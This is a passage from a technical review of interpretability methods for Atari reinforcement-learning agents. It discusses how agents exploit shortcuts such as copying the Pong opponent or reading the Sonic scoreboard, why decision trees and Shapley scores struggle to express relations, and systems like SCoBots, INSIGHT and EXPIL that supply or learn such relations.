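In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored roughly twice as high as the deep Q-network (DQN), but with sticky actions it lost nearly all of that score. The DQN's score barely changed. A high score in a repeatable game therefore does not show that an agent responds to what is on the screen, though this DQN evidently did, at least in these five games.

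Agents can still play from memory when a game's randomness is switched off. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program that copies Frogger at every frame and tries each of the five actions. From the program's results, the paper estimates that a naive policy could score between 32 and 36 with four lives in the repeatable version. Researchers now commonly add randomness by training with sticky actions, which *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used set of training programs, switches on by default.

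The Pong agents that copied their opponent had trained with the same 25% chance of a repeated action. This made memorised sequences useless but didn't discourage the paddle shortcut, because the opponent follows the ball whether or not the agent's paddle responds on time. This kind of randomness removes cues that depend on an exact schedule but doesn't change relations between objects.

### The kill shot in Pong

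An earlier Pong agent may have relied on such a schedule. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained a deep agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

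They changed their minds after making importance maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. As the ball approached and the agent moved into position for the shot, blurring its own paddle affected the output, but blurring almost anything else, including the ball, did not. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent by learning a precise series of actions that wins the point because the ball and the opponent always behave in the same way.

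The maps would also fit an agent that predicts the ball's path from its position and velocity. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, and their agent could remember information from earlier, unblurred frames. If it had already worked out the ball's course, it would not need to see the ball in the current frame. Predicting the path is good play and would still work against a different opponent, whereas a memorised series of actions would not. Testing the agent with sticky actions would help distinguish the two explanations.

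### The scoreboard in Sonic

*Sonic the Hedgehog* has a clock on the screen, so an agent can use time as a cue without any memory. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained deep agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Importance maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner. Because a level plays out the same way each time, the scoreboard is a good indication of the agent's progress and therefore of what it should do next.

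Two experiments supported this. In the first, the researchers hid everything, even Sonic, except the scoreboard. The agent still learned to collect a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the level of reward at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. In the second, they covered only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

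The ordinary agents were therefore using a shortcut that lowered their rewards on new levels. The reduction was modest, though, and even with the scoreboard covered, test rewards stayed far below the 5,000 that agents reached in training. Because the rectangle hid the whole scoreboard, the experiment does not separate the effect of the clock from that of anything else displayed there.

An object-centric vocabulary could easily expose this shortcut if it included the number on the clock. A tree could test that number directly, and a reader would see at once that the agent acts by the clock. If the vocabulary gave only the clock's position, size and colour, as OCAtari does for the objects in Pong, it could not expose the shortcut, because those values stay the same throughout the level.

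Song and colleagues' maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which indicate progress too because they slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards. Someone listing the objects in this game would probably treat the clouds as scenery and leave them out.

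## Why does a list of single properties hide a relation?

A relation such as the gap between a paddle and the ball can stay hidden even when the object list includes both positions. A decision tree that tests one property at a time may need hundreds of rules to express a comparison that a person can state in a few words. Importance scores for single properties may miss the comparison or fail to show how the properties combine.

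### One comparison, hundreds of rules

Suppose the agent's paddle is at height $p$ and the ball is at height $b$, each a whole number from 1 to $n$, counting downwards from the top of the screen. The agent moves up if $p > b$, which means that its paddle is lower than the ball, and otherwise stays where it is. With $n = 4$ the whole policy fits in a small table:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
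|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 1** | stay | stay | stay | stay |
| **p = 2** | up | stay | stay | stay |
| **p = 3** | up | up | stay | stay |
| **p = 4** | up | up | up | stay |

A tree that tests one property at a time, for example "is $p$ at most 2?", can only cut this table along horizontal and vertical lines. Each leaf (an end point of the tree, where it gives an action) therefore covers a rectangular block of cells and gives them all the same action. The number of leaves depends on how many blocks it takes to cover the table without mixing "up" and "stay" in the same block.

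The agent should stay in the $n$ cells on the diagonal, where $p = b$. If one leaf held two of these cells, at heights $i$ and $j$ with $i < j$, its block would also contain the cell with $p = j$ and $b = i$. The agent should move up there, so the leaf would give the wrong action in at least one cell. Each diagonal cell therefore needs its own leaf.

The same argument works for the $n - 1$ cells just below the diagonal, where $p = b + 1$ and the agent moves up. If one leaf held the cells with $b = i$ and $b = j$, again with $i < j$, its block would also contain the cell with $p = i + 1$ and $b = j$. There the paddle is no lower than the ball, and the agent should stay. So these cells need a leaf each too, and they cannot share one with a diagonal cell because the actions differ. The tree needs at least

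$$n + (n - 1) = 2n - 1$$

leaves.

It does not need more than that. The tree can first test whether $p = 1$, in which case the agent stays, and then whether $b = 1$, in which case the agent moves up. The remaining cases form the same table with one row and one column fewer. Every round uses two leaves, and the last remaining cell uses one.

A tree with $p - b$ among its inputs needs one test, whether $p - b$ is greater than 0, and two leaves. Without that input, the same comparison takes 311 leaves, because the vertical range in Pong is about 156 pixels.

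All 311 leaves give the right action, but none of them contains the comparison. One path might move the agent up when the paddle is below the middle of the screen and the ball is above it, which looks like a rule about two screen regions. To find the relation, a reader has to compare many leaves and notice that the cutoffs for the paddle and the ball rise together. In the smallest tree, a path can also have as many as 310 tests. A tree that keeps halving both ranges has at most 16 tests on any path, but it has 466 leaves.

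The same problem arises outside Pong. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls tests of a single feature axis-aligned and tests of a weighted sum of features oblique. The test on $p - b$ is oblique, with weights 1 and −1. *Geometric Decision Tree* (2010) notes that axis-aligned trees grow large because they have to approximate any slanted boundary with many small pieces.

Trees can use oblique tests instead, but finding good ones is much harder. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, counted the ways one test can divide $m$ data points with $d$ features each. There are $m \cdot d$ axis-aligned ways and $2^d \binom{m}{d}$ oblique ones. For 1,000 recorded moments with two properties each, there are 2,000 axis-aligned ways and about 2 million oblique ones. With eight properties, there are 8,000 axis-aligned ways and roughly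 $6 \times 10^{21}$ oblique ones, which is far too many for a training algorithm to try.

### A rough comparison is cheaper

The count of 311 applies to a tree that has to be right in every cell. A Pong player can be less exact, because the paddle is 16 pixels tall. If the tree only has to be right when the paddle and the ball are at least 8 pixels apart, it can use a coarse staircase with 20 leaves, which tests whether $p$ is at most 8, $b$ is at most 16, $p$ is at most 24, and so on.

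Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real Pong trees. Their tree that scored 21 had 769 nodes and therefore 385 leaves, since a tree with $K$ leaves has $2K - 1$ nodes. A score of 20 required only 127 nodes, or 64 leaves. Their trees used speeds as well as positions, so these sizes are not directly comparable with the ones above, but most of the larger tree's nodes were clearly needed only to gain the last point.

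*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect of relations more directly. When the researchers plotted the choices of a network trained on Pong against pairs of properties, some of the boundaries between actions were slanted. They then distilled networks for several Atari games into trees, some using only single properties and others also using the differences between pairs of properties. No tree restricted to single properties came close to its network's score. A short Pong program that used the differences scored 15.5, and it first tests the height of the agent's paddle minus the height of the ball.

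This seems to conflict with the perfect score of Bastani and colleagues' tree, which had no such difference among its inputs. That tree probably succeeded because of its size. The largest programs in the later study have 64 nodes, and a tree with twelve times as many can approximate the relation with many small steps. A tree that tests single properties can therefore play well if it is large enough, but few people could read a tree of that size.

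### When neither position predicts the action

Importance scores avoid the problem of size by giving each property a single number, however complicated the policy is, but they can fail even for the simple rule above.

Suppose the agent follows the ball so closely that its paddle is always one step above or one step below it, with equal chance. If we know only that the ball is at height 80, the paddle may be at 79 or 81, so the agent is as likely to move up as to stay. The same is true if we know only that the paddle is at height 80, because the ball may be at 79 or 81. Neither position alone helps predict the action, except at the top and bottom of the screen. The difference $p - b$ is always 1 or −1, and its value determines the action.

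A score that measures how well each property alone predicts the action would therefore be about zero for both positions. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) warns against such scores because they ignore interactions between features. Its example is the word "not", whose effect in a film review depends on the words around it.

The same problem can mislead the algorithm that builds the tree. VIPER trains its trees with CART, a standard method that chooses one test at a time by which gives the best immediate improvement. In this example, a first cut on either position leaves about as many "up" as "stay" moments on each side, so CART has almost no basis for choosing a cut.

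Other importance scores do detect the two positions. One common method shuffles the values of a single property across the recorded moments and measures how much worse the predictions become. Here, shuffling either the paddle's height or the ball's height would make the rule wrong about half the time, so both properties would get a high score. The scores would show that both properties matter, but not that the agent compares them. The importance maps in Pong, which highlighted the ball and both paddles, had the same weakness.

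### Sharing the credit

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a more careful score, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among the members of a team. Here the team members are the properties, and the payoff is the difference between a model's output in one situation and its average output. Let $f(S)$ be the output that someone would expect if they knew only the properties in the set $S$. The Shapley value of property $i$ is

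$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the number of properties and the sum runs over every set $S$ that does not contain $i$. In words, imagine learning the properties one by one in every possible order. The Shapley value is the average change in the expected output at the moment when $i$ arrives.

Write 1 for "up" and 0 for "stay", and take a moment when the paddle is one step below the ball, so that the agent moves up. Without any information the expected output is ½. With one position it is still ½, and with both it is 1. Whichever position arrives first changes nothing, and the second adds ½. Averaged over the two orders, each position gets

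$$\phi_p = \phi_b = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14.$$

This is a fair division, and many people find it natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a small tree in which a patient's risk rises from 20 to 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what the Shapley value gives. But in the Pong example, a model that added a quarter for each position, without comparing the positions, would get the same two scores.

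Recent research on game-playing agents mostly considers single features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses Shapley values to explain an agent's actions, the reward it can expect, and predictions of that reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on that framework. Both divide the credit among the individual features that describe the situation. If those features are the two heights, the explanation of the agent's move should again assign a quarter to each.

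### Scores for pairs of properties

Interaction measures give pairs of properties a score of their own. For the paddle and the ball, the basic quantity is

$$\nabla_{pb} = f(\{p,b\}) - f(\{p\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between the two positions is what they contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. In the example it is $1 - ½ - ½ + ½ = ½$. When there are other properties, Lundberg and colleagues average the interaction over the sets of those properties that someone might already know. They then subtract each property's share of its interactions from its Shapley value and call the rest its main effect. Here both main effects are zero and the pair gets all the credit, which could not be seen from the single scores.

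The result depends on which situations are common, however. Keep the same rule, but let the paddle and the ball be anywhere on a 156-pixel screen, independently of each other. Then take a moment when the paddle is at 140 and the ball at 60:

| | Paddle always next to the ball | Positions independent, p = 140, b = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output knowing nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knowing only p | 0.50 | 0.89 |
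| Knowing only b | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Knowing both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Main effect of p** | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| **Main effect of b** | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| **Interaction** | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the right-hand column, the two positions appear to matter separately and hardly interact, even though the agent is making the same comparison. A paddle near the bottom of the screen is almost certainly lower than the ball, so its height alone nearly determines the action. If the positions are independent, the interaction for an upward move is roughly $½ - (p-b)/n$. It is close to ½ when the paddle is just below the ball and falls to zero when the gap is about half the screen. Anyone who uses these scores to look for a hidden relation should therefore compute them in many situations, especially those where the paddle and ball are at nearly the same height.

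A large interaction also does not show how the two properties combine. An agent with the opposite rule moves up when its paddle is higher than the ball. If its paddle is also always next to the ball, its upward moves have the same interaction of ½. To tell an agent that chases the ball from one that avoids it, the reader still has to check which positions lead to which moves.

### What pair scores cost

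The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly because the number of sets to consider doubles with each added feature, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains. In the tree-program study, the object list for the game Seaquest has 172 values, which makes about $6 \times 10^{51}$ sets.

Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method for trees, which follows all the sets through a tree at once. Their program computes the single-property scores for a model of 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. Pair scores take longer by a factor roughly equal to the number of properties, which is still manageable. But scores computed from a distilled tree may not hold for the network it imitates.

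For a network, researchers can estimate the scores from a random sample of sets or orders. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) does this for groups of any size. The number of results is then a bigger obstacle than computing time. Seaquest's 172 values form 14,706 pairs and 833,340 triples, each with its own score in every situation. Removing the values that never change leaves 54 values, which still form 1,431 pairs. *shapiq* (2024), a software package for computing interactions, comes with a warning that displaying many of them can overload users and lead them to misread the explanation.

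One way to shorten the list is to examine a group only if its smaller parts have turned out to matter. *General Pitfalls* recommends this for larger interactions, because interactions usually become weaker as the group grows. The rule would fail if it were extended to pairs in the example above, because both main effects are zero and so nobody would examine the pair.

Researchers also disagree about how to define an interaction. The usual fairness conditions allow only one formula for scoring individual features, but *SHAP-IQ* notes that it is less clear how to extend them to groups. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) credits each feature only with the change it makes when added first, and assigns the remaining credit to pairs. Its scores match Lundberg and colleagues' when there are two features, but can differ when there are more.

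### Removing the relations from SCoBots

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with and without the relation extractor in all nine of their games, for both the small neural networks and the decision trees. Without the extractor, an agent is given no relations between objects, only the properties of single objects, including their previous positions.

Removing the relations made a significant difference to the networks in only one game, Seaquest, while the trees did worse in six. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a network can recompute the relations internally and a tree cannot.

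It is easy to see how a network could do this. Each unit in the SCoBots network adds up its inputs with learned weights and replaces negative results with zero. A unit with weight 1 for the paddle and −1 for the ball computes

$$h = \max(0,\; p - b),$$

which is positive exactly when the agent should move up. One unit therefore does the work of 311 leaves, and the SCoBots network has two layers of 64. Training need not produce such a tidy unit, and the calculation may be spread over many of them. Some relations are also harder than others. A straight-line distance involves squares and a square root, which units like these can only approximate.

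The ablation supports this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers compared scores and did not look inside the networks for the missing relations, so some networks may have found another way to play. Seaquest is also an exception. According to the list of what the researchers pruned, the guided agents for that game had no relations, yet they scored 2,411 on average, compared with 1,055 for the unguided agents, which had the full set.

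A neural policy may still use a relation that is absent from its input list. If people removed only the gap between the paddles from the Pong agent's inputs, the network might still compute the gap and rely on it, but an explanation limited to the listed inputs would not mention it.

Switching to a tree makes the relation harder to use but does not rule it out. Given the heights of both paddles, a tree with 20 leaves can tell which paddle is higher whenever they are at least 8 pixels apart. A tree distilled from a network that copies the opponent would probably learn this stepwise approximation, because the network's actions are its training labels. The shortcut would then be spread across cutoffs for two separate heights, making it harder to spot than the single condition on the gap that first revealed it.

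## How much can a fixed set of relations reveal, and what does it cost?

A decision tree can test a relation directly only if that relation is one of its inputs, so what a reader can learn from a SCoBots tree depends on which functions people put into the relation extractor. Each added function lengthens the input list, which slows training and gives the reader more to check.

### The relations in SCoBots

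Delfosse and colleagues wrote one set of relations for all nine of their games. The unguided agents had the whole set. The last column shows which guided agents still had each relation after the researchers pruned the vocabulary.

| Relation | What it gives | What a test on it can expose | Guided agents that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance by axis | Signed horizontal or vertical gap between two objects | Lining up with another object, or staying on one side of it | All except Seaquest |
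| Euclidean distance | Straight-line gap between two objects | Reacting to anything close, in whatever direction | None |
| Landing point | Where one object's course passes closest to another object | Going where the ball will be instead of where it is | Tennis |
| Centre | Midpoint between two objects | Dependence on where a pair of objects is | Skiing |
| Speed | Pixels per step | Treating fast and slow objects differently | Freeway, Tennis |
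| Velocity | Movement per step in each direction | Reacting to the direction in which something moves | Pong, Skiing, Kangaroo, Asterix |
| Colour name | A category such as "red" | Treating objects differently by colour | None |
| Nearest k | Only the k objects of a kind that are closest to the player | Reacting to whichever object is nearest | Bowling, Freeway (k = 4), Skiing, Kangaroo (k = 2) |

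The landing point comes closest to the arrival height that a good Pong player needs, but the two are different. In the invented moment of play, the ball is at (80, 100) and moves by (4, 2) per step, while the agent's paddle is at (140, 120). The ball's course passes closest to the paddle after

$$t = \frac{60 \cdot 4 + 20 \cdot 2}{4^2 + 2^2} = 14$$

steps, at the point (136, 128). One step later the ball is level with the paddle horizontally, at height 130. The two-pixel difference in height hardly matters, but the published list includes only the horizontal coordinate of the landing point. That suits Tennis, where the players face each other up and down the screen. In Pong the value would be 136, which is little help in deciding how high the paddle should be.

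### What the list cannot express

The opponent's lag in Pong shows how narrow the gaps in such a list can be. How far the opponent's paddle is behind the ball is a distance between two objects, so the list covers it. In the invented moment it is $100 - 98 = 2$ pixels. How long the paddle is behind the ball is a different matter, because that requires dividing one relation by another:

$$\delta \approx \frac{D(\text{Enemy},\text{Ball}).y}{V(\text{Ball}).y} = \frac{2}{2} = 1 \text{ step}.$$

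The set also has no relation for whether the lag is growing, which depends on the ball's vertical velocity minus the paddle's. Here both move down two pixels per step, so the lag stays the same. A tree could test each velocity separately, but no single test compares them.

Trees, by contrast, can easily represent "and", because each path from the top to a leaf is a series of conditions that must all hold. The composite feature "left of a ladder and on the same floor" takes three tests, one on the horizontal distance to the ladder and two to keep the vertical distance within a narrow range. Addition and subtraction are harder to represent because each test compares one number with one cutoff.

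Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) measured how fast a decision tree grows when the right action depends on a sum. In their paper, *MoËT*, an agent has to leave a square grid through a door on the left or the right. The best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it, so the choice depends on the sum of the agent's two coordinates. A tree trained with VIPER needed 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 on a 10 by 10 grid. A model that could split on a weighted sum needed 3 nodes at every size.

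They found something similar in CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. One of their policies goes right whenever

$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1,$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The best VIPER tree for the same task was six tests deep and agreed with the network it imitated 97% of the time, compared with over 99% for the weighted sum. The sum is compact, but it is not easy to say in words what it measures.

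Several objects of the same kind can make a tree grow much faster. Suppose a level has $m$ ladders, and the agent moves left if any one of them is both to its left and on its floor. Treat each condition as a single yes-or-no test. If the first ladder fails the "left" test, the tree has to check the remaining ladders. If it passes that test but fails the "floor" test, the tree has to check them too, in a separate branch. The part that deals with the remaining ladders therefore appears twice. With $L_m$ for the number of leaves,

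$$L_m = 2L_{m-1} + 1, \qquad L_0 = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_m = 2^{m+1} - 1.$$

The rule needs 15 leaves for three ladders and 2,047 for ten. The number of leaves roughly doubles with each added ladder, and testing the conditions in a different order does not avoid this if they vary independently. A function that returns whether any ladder qualifies would reduce the rule to one test, but the SCoBots list has no such function. The nearest-k filter helps only if the ladder that matters is among the k nearest.

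The list also has no counts, so an agent that changes its behaviour when three enemies are left would again need a tree with many branches, because the tree has to check every enemy's entry.

The list also leaves out the time since an event, because it goes back only one step, but another entry may stand in for that time. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops when it returns the ball, so the ball's distance from the opponent's side indicates how long ago that happened, if the ball's speed is known.

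Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that mazes need more than objects and the relations between them. They mention path-finding methods such as A*, a standard shortest-route algorithm, as a possible addition.

### Pairs, triples and training time

It is tempting to fill such gaps by adding more functions. The cost depends on how many objects each function takes. If the extractor applies a function of $k$ objects to every combination of $N$ objects, and the function returns $n$ numbers, the input list grows by

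$$n\binom{N}{k} = n\,\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

entries. The number of combinations rises quickly:

| Objects | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

The SCoBots relations between two objects return about six numbers per pair: the distance along each axis, the straight-line distance, the landing point and the two coordinates of the midpoint. That makes about 60 numbers for the five objects in Pong and more than a thousand for twenty objects. Functions that take three objects, such as whether one lies between the other two, would add more.

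Delfosse and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant inputs make training harder, because the agent may respond to noise, and make the tree harder to inspect. The times for training one agent, in hours and minutes, show another cost:

| Game | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Deep agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7:41 | 5:42 | 10:55 |
| Tennis | 11:25 | 11:19 | 12:08 |
| Asterix | 12:12 | 7:08 | 8:07 |
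| Kangaroo | 21:21 | 6:01 | 10:43 |
| Seaquest | 25:12 | 8:53 | 10:51 |
| Mean of all nine games | 12:27 | 7:35 | 10:47 |

The researchers describe SCoBots as faster to train than deep agents, which is true of the guided ones. The unguided ones were faster in six games but much slower in Kangaroo and Seaquest, and slower on average. The extractor calculated its values one after another on an ordinary processor. Better code could therefore reduce the training times, but it would not shorten the list for a person reading the tree.

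Guidance also removed objects, properties and sometimes actions, so the savings do not come from relations alone. In Kangaroo, the guided agent could choose from only 8 of the game's 18 actions.

Pruning can save a lot of time, but it may also remove the cue needed to find a shortcut. In Pong, the researchers removed the opponent after an unguided tree had drawn their attention to it. If they had started with the pruned list, each run would have taken two hours less and the agents would have played just as well. But no tree could have contained the gap between the paddles, so the researchers would have had no reason to suspect that deep agents follow the opponent.

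In Seaquest, pruning can hide a dependence in another way. It removed all of the guided agent's relations but kept the objects' positions, previous positions and orientations. If the agent reacts to its distance from an enemy, its tree has to approximate that distance with cutoffs on separate positions. The pruning saved more than 16 hours of training but made this kind of dependence harder to read.

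A reasonable compromise is to train one agent with the full list of relations, study its tree, and only then prune. In Seaquest this adds about a day of training, which seems acceptable for a single game. The approach becomes less practical as the number of objects grows, and even a long list contains only the kinds of relation that somebody thought of.

### Listing every pair of colours

Earlier researchers had tried an even larger vocabulary. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know why the deep Q-network (DQN) played Atari games so well. They suspected that much of its success came from the kinds of pattern its design makes easy to detect, so they gave similar patterns to a much simpler learner. It estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of yes-or-no features:

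$$Q(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features for situation $s$ and action $a$, and $\theta$ contains the learned weights.

The researchers divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles. A basic feature records whether a certain colour appears in a certain tile. A pairwise feature records whether two colours appear at a certain offset anywhere on the screen, for example yellow three tiles below red. Another group of features compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which captures movement. In their final version, the starting points were patches of a single colour, called blobs, instead of single pixels, and the tiles were smaller. After 200 million frames of training, the average Pong scores were:

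| Features | Number of features | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in space | 6,885,440 | 10.9 |
| Pairs in space and time | 20,598,848 | 18.9 |
| Pairs of blobs in space and time | 114,702,400 | 20.1 |

A separate comparison shows how much the relative positions mattered. An older set of features also contained pairs of colours, but tied each pair to fixed places on the screen. After 5,000 games of training, an agent using that set scored −19.0 in Pong, barely better than random play. An agent using features that recorded only the offset between the colours scored 4.9 after the same number of games.

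These features ignore where on the screen a pair occurs, so a single one can express "a bullet is just above an alien somewhere". A tree with a separate entry for each alien would need many branches to express the same thing. But Liang and colleagues note that pairwise features are less effective in games that require a view of the whole screen, such as Breakout and Space Invaders, where DQN did better.

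Each of these features can be described in words, but 115 million weights are too many for anyone to read. Most of them don't affect any given decision. If a Pong screen has six blobs, only about 60 features are active: 6 for the blobs themselves, up to 21 for pairs on the current screen and up to 36 for pairs across time. A patient reader could look up those weights for a single move, including the weight for the offset between the two paddles. Liang and colleagues compared scores across games and did not examine individual moves, so their results do not show whether these agents copied the opponent.

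### Eight values for Pong

At the opposite extreme, Bastani and colleagues used a Pong tree whose eight inputs describe only the ball and the agent's own paddle. They kept the input short so that they could prove things about the policy. For five random moments of play, they calculated how far all the inputs could shift at once without changing the tree's action. The results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. On a neural network with the same inputs, a checking program took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the moments and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

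A proof of this kind applies to the tree, not to the network it imitated. If the network was copying the opponent, the only sign would be moments when the tree could not match the network's actions. These would probably be rare, because the opponent's paddle stays so close to the ball's height.

### Who should choose the relations?

The best argument for letting people choose the relations is that they can read the list and change it. Kangaroo is a good example. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the unguided agents learned to do that. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this with an extra reward that uses the floor the player is on:

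$$\text{floor} = \left\lceil \frac{y - h - 16}{48} \right\rceil$$

Here $y$ is the player's vertical position, $h$ is the player's height, and the half-brackets mean rounding up, so that 0 is the top floor and 3 is the bottom one. The agent gains reward for moving left on even-numbered floors, right on odd-numbered ones, and upwards on any floor. With this reward, the guided agents completed the level. The floor number is not on the list of relations, but adding it took one line of code because the player's position and height were already available. Computing it from pixels would first require finding the player on the screen.

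A fixed list of relations can reveal some shortcuts that the experts who wrote it did not suspect. In Pong, none of the researchers seem to have suspected the gap between the paddles. It was on the list because they had applied a general distance function to pairs of objects without asking which pairs mattered. Using general functions this way can expose an unexpected pair of objects, but not an unexpected kind of calculation, such as a time lag or a count, unless someone has written a function for that calculation.

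The objection is stronger when experts prune the relations, because they must judge each one in advance. In Boxing, the researchers removed the objects' previous positions, speeds and velocities, along with some other entries. The guided agent averaged 69 points, compared with 97 for the unguided one. The scores do not show which removal was responsible for the gap, but without information about movement an agent cannot tell whether its opponent is approaching or retreating. If the researchers had trained only the guided agent, they might have concluded that 69 was the best their method could do.

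AIML Lab's *Scobots Poster* proposes that a language model with information about the game could supply the relations instead of an expert. That would make it easier to try many more relations, possibly including some that experts would have missed. But most descriptions of Pong are about hitting the ball, so a model that relies on them may also be unlikely to suggest measuring how long the opponent's paddle lags behind the ball.

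## Can the missing relations and combinations be learned?

Several research groups have tried to make systems learn the relations that a predefined list leaves out. One system learns equations over the coordinates of objects, another learns new true-or-false statements about objects, and a third learns what a relation such as "left of" should mean in a particular game. All three can express relations that nobody wrote down, and people can read at least part of what each system learns. None of the papers demonstrates a previously unknown shortcut, although one reports finding the Pong shortcut again using a different method.

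### Equations over coordinates

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built INSIGHT, a system whose policy is a set of equations that use the positions of objects. To find these positions, the researchers recorded about 10,000 frames of a trained agent's play, used existing image models to outline and track the objects, and trained a smaller network to predict each object's coordinates from the picture. The equations receive the coordinates from the last four frames, so they can calculate speeds and accelerations.

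An equation learner then turns the coordinates into a score for each action. It forms weighted sums of the coordinates and applies simple operations to them, such as squaring a sum, cubing it, or multiplying two sums. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the results. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights towards zero, which keeps the equations short.

The gap between the two paddles in Pong is easy to express this way, as a sum with weights 1 and −1. The ball's arrival height is harder, because it requires dividing by the ball's horizontal speed and the equation learner cannot divide. But the agent only needs to know whether the ball will arrive above or below its paddle. If the ball is moving right and does not bounce off a wall, it will arrive below the paddle whenever

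$$v_y\,(x_{\text{paddle}} - x_{\text{ball}}) - v_x\,(y_{\text{paddle}} - y_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

In the invented moment of play, the formula gives $2 \cdot 60 - 4 \cdot 20 = 40$, so the agent should move down. The formula is hypothetical, but it takes only two multiplications, and INSIGHT could learn it without anyone adding a function for arrival height.

Conditions that must all hold at once are a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their equations cannot express logical operations. For "left of a ladder and on the same floor", an equation could lower the score for moving right as the vertical distance to the ladder grows, but it could not switch sharply between floors. Decision trees handle "and" easily but, unlike these equations, handle sums badly.

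During training, a neural policy plays the game and the equations learn to imitate it. INSIGHT had a higher average score than a comparable neural agent in seven of nine Atari games. It scored 20.9 in Pong, compared with 20.4 for the neural agent, and 410 in Breakout, compared with 260. It scored slightly lower in Beam Rider and Q*bert. Each average comes from only three training runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

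The equations are short enough to print but can still be hard to understand. When the researchers gave them to the language model GPT-4 without further guidance, the explanation they got was only that the policy was complex and combined its inputs non-linearly. They got better explanations by leading it through the equations step by step. For single decisions, they also provided the gradients, which measure how much a small change in each coordinate would affect the likelihood of the chosen action.

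In Luo and colleagues' Pong example, the ball's coefficients were too small to appear in the explanation of the policy, while one of the opponent's coordinates noticeably affected whether the agent stayed still. For one upward move, the position of the opponent's paddle influenced the decision more than the ball did. Luo and colleagues suspected that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing, and noted that Delfosse and colleagues had observed something similar.

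This is a point in favour of learned equations, because nobody had given INSIGHT the gap between the paddles as an input. However, the shortcut was already known, and a high sensitivity to the opponent does not show that the agent compares the two paddles. If the agent responded only to the gap, moving both paddles down by the same amount would leave the action's score unchanged. The sensitivities to the two paddles would then be equal in size and opposite in sign, and a reader could check this from the gradients.

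The reader would also have to check GPT-4's wording. In the same example, GPT-4 misdescribed the movement of the agent's own paddle. It also claimed that one action became less likely as the paddle moved up, although the effect on one part of the equation was hard to determine.

### Statements built from distance and direction

Logical rules are better suited to combinations. They consist of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as "the enemy is close to the player". People usually write the predicates in advance. In *EXPIL*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024) developed a method that invents them from recordings of a trained agent.

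The method measures the distance between two objects and the direction of one from the other. It divides each measurement into narrow ranges, and each range becomes a candidate predicate. In Getout, one of the test games, the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. For this game, 100 ranges of distance and 90 of direction gave more than 800 candidates for the various pairs of objects.

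EXPIL then gives each candidate two scores for every action. Let $S_a^+$ be the recorded moments when the agent took action $a$, let $S_a^-$ be all the other moments, and let $r_e(s)$ be 1 if the statement $e$ is true at moment $s$ and 0 if it is false. The scores are

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{|S_a^+|}\sum_{s \in S_a^+} r_e(s), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|S_a^-|}\sum_{s \in S_a^-} \bigl(1 - r_e(s)\bigr).$$

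Suppose a statement is true in 600 of the 800 moments when the agent jumped and in 80 of the 1,600 moments when it did something else. Its necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.95, so it describes the jumps fairly well.

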